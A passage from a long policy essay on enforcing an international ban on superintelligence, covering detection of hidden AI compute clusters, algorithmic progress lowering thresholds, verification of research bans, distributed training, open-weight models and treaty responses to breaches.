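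Money is a weaker clue. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, 10,000 chips cost roughly $310 million and 100,000 cost $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. A great power that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on defence could easily fit the smaller sum into a secret budget. Payments to foreign suppliers would be easier to notice. Only two of the eight enforcement proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include financial intelligence.

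The chips also need a building, a power supply and cooling. Outsiders may be able to see all three, even if they can't tell what the chips are for.

### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under inspectors' control. They divide the work of achieving this into three parts:

- preventing violations at facilities that inspectors already monitor;
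- making sure that newly manufactured chips go only to monitored facilities;
- finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They then ask how well each part works as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. They call the amount at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

There is no obvious point at which monitoring declared sites would stop working. Inspectors watch the chips individually, and if they remain unsure about a site, they can have its power cut. A lower threshold covers more sites and makes inspections more expensive, but it doesn't make any one site harder to inspect.

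Tracking new chips also works well, because few plants can make them. If chips become dangerous in smaller numbers, a secret chip factory might eventually become feasible. Even then, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

They conclude that the search for hidden capacity is likely to fail first. A small data centre has fewer staff and uses less electricity than a large one, and many more ordinary buildings resemble it. An enforcer who can't find hidden sites can monitor only the chips that governments choose to show.

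If tracking new chips works, though, inspectors have to solve this problem only once. Hidden sites could keep the chips they had when the agreement began, but they couldn't get more, and their stock would shrink as chips failed. If 5% failed each year, about 60% would still work after a decade, and by then they would be slow compared with new ones.

The proposals cover hidden chips less thoroughly than declared ones. Seven of the eight would send inspectors to known sites, and six would use satellites to look for unknown ones. The other two, including Aguirre's, have no measure for finding hidden capacity. This omission matters less for Aguirre's proposal, because exceeding its ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a very large site or a lot of time.

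### What gives a data centre away

A data centre differs visibly from other buildings mainly in its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat, which would normally require rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips and servers fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A small building with a row of tall towers beside it therefore stands out in a satellite image.

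A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents gives off only about one megawatt of heat, and designs of this size use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. These chillers are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, and hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them too. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

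The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need for a training run at 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten don't describe the equipment of a 100,000-chip site in detail, so its power figure is scaled up from those of the smaller sites.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If the owner builds openly | If the owner tries to hide it | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
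|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody can rule it out | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Nobody can rule it out | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 29 days | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside | 290 days | 800 years |

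A country that agreed to MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP could exceed it in a month with a site that looks like a small hospital from above. The same site would need 80 years to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP.

Monitoring electricity use has similar limits. Electricity companies can see a customer who draws 10 megawatts around the clock, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do this too. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts would not stand out among millions of ordinary customers. Foreign inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, and its records don't cover power that a site generates itself.

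Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but they also show only a building's exterior, and a government can close its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibration and noise from cooling machinery, even underground, but only if somebody has placed them near a site already under suspicion. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little because the chips in a training run exchange most of their data inside the building.

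Combining these methods still helps, because a building that looks ordinary from space may use a surprising amount of electricity, and a factory with a large electricity bill may have no industrial machinery.

### How good is the 10-megawatt figure?

The claim that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts rests on one small test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer published a program for recognising data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

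Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that range.

The result also doesn't show how many innocent buildings a search would flag. If a country has a million buildings of roughly the right size and the program wrongly flags one in a thousand, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads to check, perhaps to find one real site. They could do this over several years if they had the right to visit, but an intelligence agency working from abroad would have to narrow the list in some other way.

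Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may do better. They are least certain about deliberate concealment. They say they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they don't estimate how likely a government would be to keep one secret. They consider only specialised AI chips, which leaves open whether somebody could break the rule with large numbers of consumer graphics cards.

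The amount of computing power a megawatt can run will change too. Koopmanschap and Barten count about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which is low if it includes all the cooling. But newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If they did twice as much, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents and look the same from outside.

### Who would have to know

People who work on a secret AI programme could reveal what happens inside buildings that satellites can only photograph from outside. The programme would need researchers, engineers to keep the chips running, builders, buyers, guards and officials, but most of them wouldn't have to know its purpose. A machinist who makes centrifuge parts for a secret nuclear programme may well wonder what they are for, whereas a builder who works on a secret data centre sees only a data centre. The people able to report a breach could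 therefore be far fewer than the people employed.

If 500 people know the programme is forbidden, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any year, the secret has about a 78% chance of coming out within three years. At the much lower rate implied by the Soviet biological programme, the chance is less than 1%.

Five of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison would protect whistleblowers. To use that protection, employees must know what the agreement forbids and be able to reach inspectors without going through the government that is breaking it. They will also want to know what will happen to their families. Asylum and a large reward would probably persuade more people than a promise of legal protection at home. Ten million dollars would be a generous reward, but it is only about 3% of what a secret programme would spend on 10,000 chips.

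Four of the proposals include interviews or human intelligence. Inspectors could ask people at declared sites where their former colleagues had gone, then compare the answers. If a government had moved 50 specialists to a secret site, many people would have to give consistent explanations for the specialists' absence. Inspectors would have to hold the interviews without officials in the room.

Two proposals also call for monitoring where AI researchers work. This is feasible because the most skilled researchers are few and many are known by name. A halt in publishing is a less useful warning than it was during the Manhattan Project, because leading AI companies already keep much of their research secret and a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined one.

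Intelligence agencies can recruit informants inside a programme without anybody's permission. An AI Frontiers article describes state espionage organisations with more than 1,000 staff, which could run years-long operations and recruit agents at every level of an AI project. The article is about stealing American AI systems, but an agency that can steal a project's secrets can also report that the project exists.

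As AI improves, a secret programme may become harder to detect through the people who work on it. If AI systems take over much of the programming and research, a government could run the programme with fewer people, and those it no longer needs might include the ones most likely to have doubts.

### How the chances of detection add up

Suppose that all these methods together have a 30% chance each year of exposing a particular programme. If each year's search is independent of the last, the chance of finding the programme within three years is:

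1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

Nobody has measured the yearly chance of detecting a secret AI programme, and 30% may be optimistic. The best-known secret weapons programmes stayed hidden from the public for a median of nine years. A constant yearly chance of about 7% would produce the same median and expose only about 20% of programmes within three years. Foreign governments often knew sooner than the public, though, and most of those programmes didn't face inspectors with the right to visit undeclared sites.

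The assumption of independence matters as much as the 30%. Three methods, such as satellite images, purchase records and informants, that each have an 11% chance a year of finding the programme would together have about a 30% chance if they fail independently. If a government's precautions always defeat either all three or none, the combined chance is 11% a year, and the chance over three years falls from 66% to 30%.

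The results of different years may also be linked, because some programmes are better hidden than others. The next table compares three cases with the same 30% chance of discovery in the first year. In the middle column, half the programmes have a 50% chance of discovery each year and half have a 10% chance. In the last column, searchers find 30% of programmes in the first year and can never find the rest.

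| Years of searching | Every programme equally easy to find | Half easy, half hard to find | 30% easy, 70% impossible to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 69% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 83% | 30% |

In the middle case, a programme that has gone undetected for three years is probably one of the well-hidden ones, so the chance of finding it in the fourth year is about 16%, not 30%. Inspectors who have found nothing for years should therefore try new methods. A new informant or a right to visit another kind of site may help more than another year of the same satellite images.

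### Why inspectors need not find every cluster

A defender of the rule can concede that inspectors will miss some hidden chips. To prevent superintelligence, they only need to find any cluster large enough to build it, in time to stop the project. This is the main reply to the sceptic's claim that a state could build the system in secret.

The reply works because a cluster a tenth as large needs ten times as long to do the same work. Shrinking the cluster that much therefore helps a violator stay hidden only if it cuts the yearly risk of discovery by more than a factor of ten.

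A smaller secret site is harder to find, but it can be more likely to be caught before it finishes because training takes longer. Suppose that superintelligence requires a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would finish in 290 days. If its yearly risk of detection were 30%, it would have about a 25% chance of being caught before then. A site with 10,000 would need eight years, so even a 5% yearly risk would give it a 33% chance of being caught before it finished.

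If 10²⁵ FLOP is enough, the reply fails. The 10,000-chip site would finish in a month, and even at a 30% yearly risk of detection, inspectors would have only a 3% chance of finding it before then. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether a single training run is the right thing to count. Developers also use a lot of computing on experiments before the final run, which would give inspectors more time to find the site.

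A low legal ceiling gives inspectors more room for error. If a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and catastrophic danger begins at 10²⁷, a state would have to exceed the limit a thousandfold to reach that danger. Inspectors would miss many smaller breaches, but they would have time to catch a state that kept increasing the size of its runs.

### The hidden programme in *AI 2040*

The most detailed version of this reply comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centres, and the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can slow superintelligence down but not prevent it.

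In one branch of the scenario, China agrees to the deal but runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and developers use around half of them for AI research and development. The covert project therefore has 0.25% of the world's AI computing power, or 0.5% of what developers use for research and development. An open national project could be much larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that an American one could gather about 27 million.

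The AI Futures Project thinks such a covert project would be too slow. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a state using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, say that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that governments could declare.

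But a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would break every ceiling that anyone has seriously proposed. At 40% utilisation, the chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half, and one of 10²⁷ in 58 days. The project would be too small to build superintelligence only if that takes far more computing than those ceilings allow, or years of research that a small project can do only slowly.

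The estimate of more than a decade also depends heavily on how much progress comes from computing. In the scenario, an open race starting with about 100 million H100-equivalents in research reaches superintelligence in a year or two. If computing were all that mattered, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need 200 years to do what 100 million do in one. The estimate must therefore rest on the covert project getting a lot of help from better methods, or needing much less computing than a whole industry does. A modest change in either assumption could shorten the decade to a few years.

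The project's size would make it easier to find. Five hundred thousand H100-equivalents would fill five sites of 100,000 or fifty of 10,000. If each of fifty sites had a 5% yearly chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty would stay hidden for the first year would be about 8%. At 1% per site, it would be about 61%. The sites would share suppliers and staff, so inspectors who found one might quickly find more, but a disguise that worked at one site might also work at all fifty.

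On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader quotes the scenario's estimate that the covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough. The scenario's conclusion is that a government would not find it worth trying. The reader objects that China would gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal slows America down. This is true, but China would get the same benefit by signing and not cheating. The covert project adds a chance of up to 10% of winning, but risks whatever happens if somebody finds it. If the punishment is mild, that could still look like a good gamble.

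A 10% chance that a secret programme succeeds is also high for everyone else. If three states each ran one with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 27%.

### Programmes that began before the rule

The reply is weakest against a state that starts early. Negotiating a treaty would take months or years, and a government that expected one could hide chips before anyone began to count them. The register that inspectors later checked would then be accurate for the remaining chips but omit the hidden ones.

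The AI Futures Project estimates that China could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power in this way, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). The estimate assumes a competent diversion effort that began a year before the deal and gave the United States no unambiguous evidence of a violation. It is an 80% range, meaning the project sees a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, China could obtain between 200,000 and 2.8 million of them.

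The median estimate is 1.5 million, three times the size of the covert project in the scenario, but it doesn't account for the chance that somebody finds the chips later. The range also assumes that American officials carry out their side of the plan competently. According to the post, team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Governments could reduce this advantage by starting a chip register before they agree on anything else. A register would not commit anyone to a ban, and companies could begin reporting sales while diplomats were still negotiating thresholds. Chips that disappeared before they were recorded would be much harder to account for than those that went missing later, which would at least leave a gap in the records.

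An early programme could also start with a better model. A state whose companies had trained the most advanced systems before the ban would already have the weights, and could run copies on hidden chips without a new training run. If 10,000 H100s produce about 20 million word fragments a second, as in the earlier example, they can run 200,000 copies at 100 fragments a second each. If the model could do useful AI research, these copies might be able to improve it even at a site far too small to train a rival system from scratch.

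This is an upper limit, because the copies would have to share the 10,000 chips with their experiments. But it shows why the date of the agreement matters so much. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project says that covert projects are "much more worrying" if the deal starts when AI is already rapidly speeding up its own development. He thinks the position looks very good if the deal starts a year before AI can automate programming, as in the scenario, and better still if it starts earlier.

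A hidden project can also learn from open research. *AI 2040* would make developers publish their methods so that governments and outside experts could check them. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage from the scenario in which a Chinese company discovers how to make AI systems learn on the job. *AI 2040* says the discovery would be "a huge gift" to any covert project. It tries to limit the damage by slowing the search for new methods and letting progress come mainly from larger declared clusters, which a hidden project cannot copy.

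Secrecy wouldn't entirely solve this problem. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter considers an alternative in which Chinese and American officials watch each other's laboratories but publish nothing. If the laboratories discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know, and each could use it on hidden chips without the other finding out. Astral Codex Ten predicts that agreements between states that don't trust each other will become impossible once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous system, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

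## Restricting research as the compute needed falls

Better training methods lower the compute needed for a given capability. This algorithmic progress is the main factor in how soon university-grade hardware could train a dangerous system. A treaty can fix a threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, but a year later, developers with better methods will get a more capable model from the same compute. They can also reproduce last year's model with fewer chips, at a site that is harder to find.

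Governments could keep lowering the compute threshold and search for ever smaller clusters. They could also try to slow the research that reduces the compute needed. MIRI's draft treaty would do this by banning some of that research.

### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing the compute used to train models of similar ability in different years. If the newer model used a fifth as much compute as the older one, methods have become five times as efficient.

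In the most cited estimate, a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

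Later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) looked for models that had matched earlier ones with less compute than any model before them. The compute needed fell by a median of about tenfold a year, but individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by Aaron Scher in December 2025, reported a still faster rate. For each of several scores on an index of capabilities, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with record-low compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement. These figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. They don't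 directly show how quickly developers are approaching a capability that no model has. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. A commenter on the full version of the paper thought the results too high, partly because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks.

Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess was that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, including gains from later stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. He added that this guess could easily change. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, so each estimate depends on few models. Ho had also assumed in one study that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. A critic argued that dropping this assumption could make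 the estimated rate up to nine times slower.

### What this does to the search for hidden clusters

Suppose that training a system with some dangerous capability takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year and the training time stays the same, the number of chips needed after *t* years is:

100,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ

The table shows how long the number takes to fall to three smaller sizes.

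| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Satellites have reliably found only sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, and MIRI's draft would let anyone keep a cluster of up to sixteen H100-equivalents undeclared. Even at the slowest of these rates, in about two years a site that is difficult to hide today could shrink to the smallest size that satellites reliably find. A violator willing to train for longer could use a smaller site, and so would reach that size sooner.

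The calculation assumes that new methods work as well on small clusters as on large ones, and that the compute needed for capabilities nobody has reached yet will fall as fast as it has for existing ones. Most importantly, it assumes that progress would continue at the same speed under a ban.

Some evidence suggests that progress would slow down. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new ways of building language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. They concluded that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from just two innovations that pay off more in larger runs, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

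If Gundlach and colleagues are right, companies gained much of their measured efficiency by spending more on training, and a ban on large runs would end that source of gains. A violator who moved to a smaller cluster would also lose part of the efficiency already gained. But they extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³, a hundred thousand times larger.

A compute limit is less effective at stopping improvements in training data. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than larger runs do. One early distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities while using about 3% as much training compute. Developers could keep finding such savings without exceeding the compute limit.

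### What a research ban would forbid

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they think a limit on compute would fail without it. They worry that the compute needed could fall suddenly as well as steadily. By one estimate, the transformer cut it 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the historical rate. If a similar discovery were made during a ban, a violator who learned of it would need about 14,000 chips instead of 100,000, and inspectors might get no warning. A different approach to AI might also work with far less compute than current methods use.

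Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- better designs for AI chips.

Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research.

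The exemption for applications is sensible, but it would be hard to apply. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 as a way to translate between languages. A regulator would probably have approved that work as a specific application, but the transformer has since become the basis of almost every general-purpose language model.

Estimates of how much a ban would slow progress are largely guesswork. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future research. In his later work on checking compliance with such a ban, Scher gives a speculative estimate that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because he expects most researchers to obey the law and investors to avoid illegal projects. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold reduction in the chips needed would take 21 years instead of 2.1 at the historical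 rate, or ten years instead of one at Ho's best guess. Progress might slow less, since the people who carried on could concentrate on the most promising ideas. A government running a secret programme could also protect its researchers from prosecution.

### How inspectors would check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is the most detailed study of how to verify a research ban. Scher doesn't try to settle which research governments should prohibit. He considers three kinds of violator: a state with a secret project, an established AI company, and academics or other small groups working on their own. He lists 28 methods that could help, ranked by his informal judgement of their costs and benefits. He didn't test them, so the study doesn't show how often they would succeed.

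| What the methods cover | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Inspectors need some clue about whom to investigate |
| Organisations known to do similar work | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, review of papers before publication | An organisation has to be known to the inspectors |
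| Chips in monitored facilities | 5 | Review of training code, checks on what AI models are working on | They miss chips outside the monitored facilities |
| The spread of models and methods | 3 | Limits on AI that can do AI research, better security for algorithms | Company security probably can't keep out a well-funded state |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most likely to uncover secret projects. He suggests copying an American programme that has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who report financial crimes. They receive between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. He also includes lie detectors because even a weak signal might prompt a closer look, although scientists have not shown that they work reliably for screening.

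Search warrants would be useful because researchers usually keep records of their experiments. Scher would model inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though no member has ever used this power. MIRI's draft is weaker because it requires consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

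For known organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody could trick it.

The study's most useful idea is that inspectors could review the code for every substantial run on the large clusters they already monitor. A violator might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but would want a large cluster to exploit it. If the violator used a monitored cluster, inspectors could notice a method that nobody had published before the ban. To avoid this, the violator would need a large hidden cluster as well, which is much easier to find than a few researchers with a new idea.

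### Why research is harder to detect than weapons work

Scher thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs that take up much physical space, and research needs relatively few chips. An earlier study by Peter Barnett of MIRI traced the new methods used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these methods with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is half the size of the largest undeclared cluster MIRI's draft would allow, and Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster in the world.

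The other half needed more compute, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret project with only eight chips might therefore collect promising ideas without learning which would help it build a superintelligent system. Nobody outside the companies knows how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research.

Inspectors could also watch the researchers. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with the necessary skills in the thousands or tens of thousands, but the total depends on whom they count:

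- The leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff.
- A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget.
- About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.
- Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

Interviewing the 5,000 company researchers is practical. If an interviewer can do 200 interviews a year, 50 interviewers could speak to every researcher twice a year. Covering the conference attendees as often would take 700 interviewers, which is still a small agency. The drafters would also monitor where researchers work. They point to a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Offering AI researchers well-paid legal work could prevent more violations than interviews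 would detect.

Both measures assume that dangerous research requires people who are already known. The drafters admit that a few unknown researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI.

### When AI systems do the research

A ban that relies on watching people will weaken if AI systems can do those people's work. AI companies reported large increases in such automation in 2026. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled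 researcher a few days.

These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26% estimate. Writing most of the code is different from deciding which experiments to run. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). The figures suggest that human researchers are still necessary, but give little reason to expect that they will remain so throughout a ban of several decades.

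If AI systems can do the work alone, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. The 16 chips that anyone could own under MIRI's draft could run up to about 320 copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, at the speed assumed earlier. Inspectors couldn't interview these copies, notice that they had changed jobs, or learn about the project from a defector among them.

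The copies would still have to test their ideas, using the same 16 chips they run on. If progress depends on large experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, hundreds of AI researchers would achieve little this way, but they could be dangerous if better data and small experiments are enough. Whether progress requires large experiments matters more for a research ban than the exact number of human experts.

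AI systems that do research are easier to control than human researchers in one respect, because inspectors can read everything a model writes in a monitored data centre without the legal and moral objections to doing the same to people. Scher also suggests letting monitored chips run only approved models. Neither measure helps with hidden chips, so he would rather prevent anyone from training a model that can automate AI research. One of his examples is a rule limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. This is far stricter than current practice and would probably make the models poor programmers. The rule also works only if governments agree on it before anyone has trained a model that can automate AI research.

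### Training across many small clusters

Developers can also divide a training run among clusters in different places. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges updates with the others over the internet. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes this as one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on unmonitored chips. Frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods, and one group reported in 2026 that it had trained a model with 72 billion weights this way.

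Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. This is less than half the earlier figure of five years because their estimate assumes faster 8-bit calculations and 50% utilisation. Twenty such clusters could complete the run together in about 37 days if they lost no time to slow connections. The run would still be illegal, but each cluster would be small enough that its owner would not have to declare it. Inspectors would have to prove what the owners had done with the chips, because possessing them would not itself be a breach. Halving the limit to eight chips would only raise the number of clusters needed to 40.

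Barnett suggests limiting how much memory an undeclared cluster may have, which would restrict the size of the model it could train. Internet companies could also look for unusual traffic. A full set of updates for a 72-billion-weight model is about 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Twenty sites that repeatedly exchanged that much data might stand out, but a competent violator would compress the data, send it less often or disguise it.

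Better methods of distributed training would also weaken one of the checks inside monitored data centres, where inspectors hope to prevent training by slowing the connections between groups of chips. MIRI's draft therefore bans research on these methods, but the ban can't remove methods that developers have already published.

### Models that anyone can download

A research ban also can't recall a model whose weights are public. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and 16 H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory. An undeclared cluster of that size could therefore run such a model, and the cluster's owner could train the model further or use it to produce training data for another.

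MIRI's drafters judged that the open models available when the draft was published could do little to advance superintelligence, so those models were not a great problem for the draft. But if a company released a model that could do AI research by itself, inspectors would have to find every small cluster able to run it, which Barnett thinks could be effectively impossible.

Keeping the weights secret would not fully solve the problem. Ordinary training produces many copies and intermediate versions of a model, and nobody has found a way to prove that all of them have been deleted. A government that had trained a dangerous model before joining a ban could delete every copy and still fail to convince its rivals.

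Barnett considers both the release of such a model and continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. He warns that nobody can tell in advance which discovery or release will make a ban unworkable, so he recommends that governments act early. The advice follows from the argument, though it comes from an institute that already wants a halt. A government that thinks the danger is remote would have to restrict research now to keep open the option of a ban it may never want.

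### Scientific freedom and surveillance

Restricting research would do more harm than restricting chips. Scientists would have to show their plans and results to officials, and some would go to prison for work that is legal and admired today. They could also break the law by accident, because it is often impossible to predict what research will lead to. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse his methods for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. For example, a government could control its scientists using software that records everything they do at work.

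It is also unclear whether such a ban would be constitutional in the United States. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret as soon as someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. It then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law violates freedom of speech.

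Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that banning one more dangerous technology would barely add to state power. They say governments already control nuclear and chemical weapons without having become totalitarian, and that the ban would apply to governments too. The comparison is fair for the large clusters, which few people own, but weaker for AI research, because universities and companies all over the world do it openly and most researchers have never worked under military secrecy.

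Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control it. To limit the abuse of inspections, they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive only to someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon. Joint control by the United States and China would also do little to protect a Chinese scientist whose government used the ban as an excuse to arrest him.

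The proponents' best reply is that delaying a ban would make enforcing it require more surveillance. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a ban today need not be particularly invasive, but that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop. The earlier calculation gives a similar figure, since a requirement of 100,000 chips that falls threefold a year reaches one chip after about ten and a half years. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes five years. Enforcing a ban by then would mean monitoring ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

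## Responding to a breach

An inspector who finds a forbidden training run has no power to stop it. Governments have to do that, by persuading the violator, pressuring it or disabling its computers. Sceptics doubt that anyone could credibly threaten a great power with either of the last two.

### From a question to an air strike

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets out a series of responses. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation, which the accused must give within five days. (The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten.) If the explanation is unconvincing, the accuser can ask for an inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search anyone who leaves. If the Executive Council concludes that a party has broken the agreement, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and call for sanctions.

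The draft calls the last step Protective Actions. A party with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or bomb the site. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Read literally, this would let a country bomb a site with a few hundred chips, although the draft also requires force to be necessary and proportionate.

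| Response | Who decides | What the United States or China could do if accused |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for an explanation | Any party | Lie |
| Inspection within 24 hours | Executive Council, by consensus | Veto it, or reject the proposed inspectors |
| Closer monitoring or surrender of chips | Executive Council, by consensus | Veto it |
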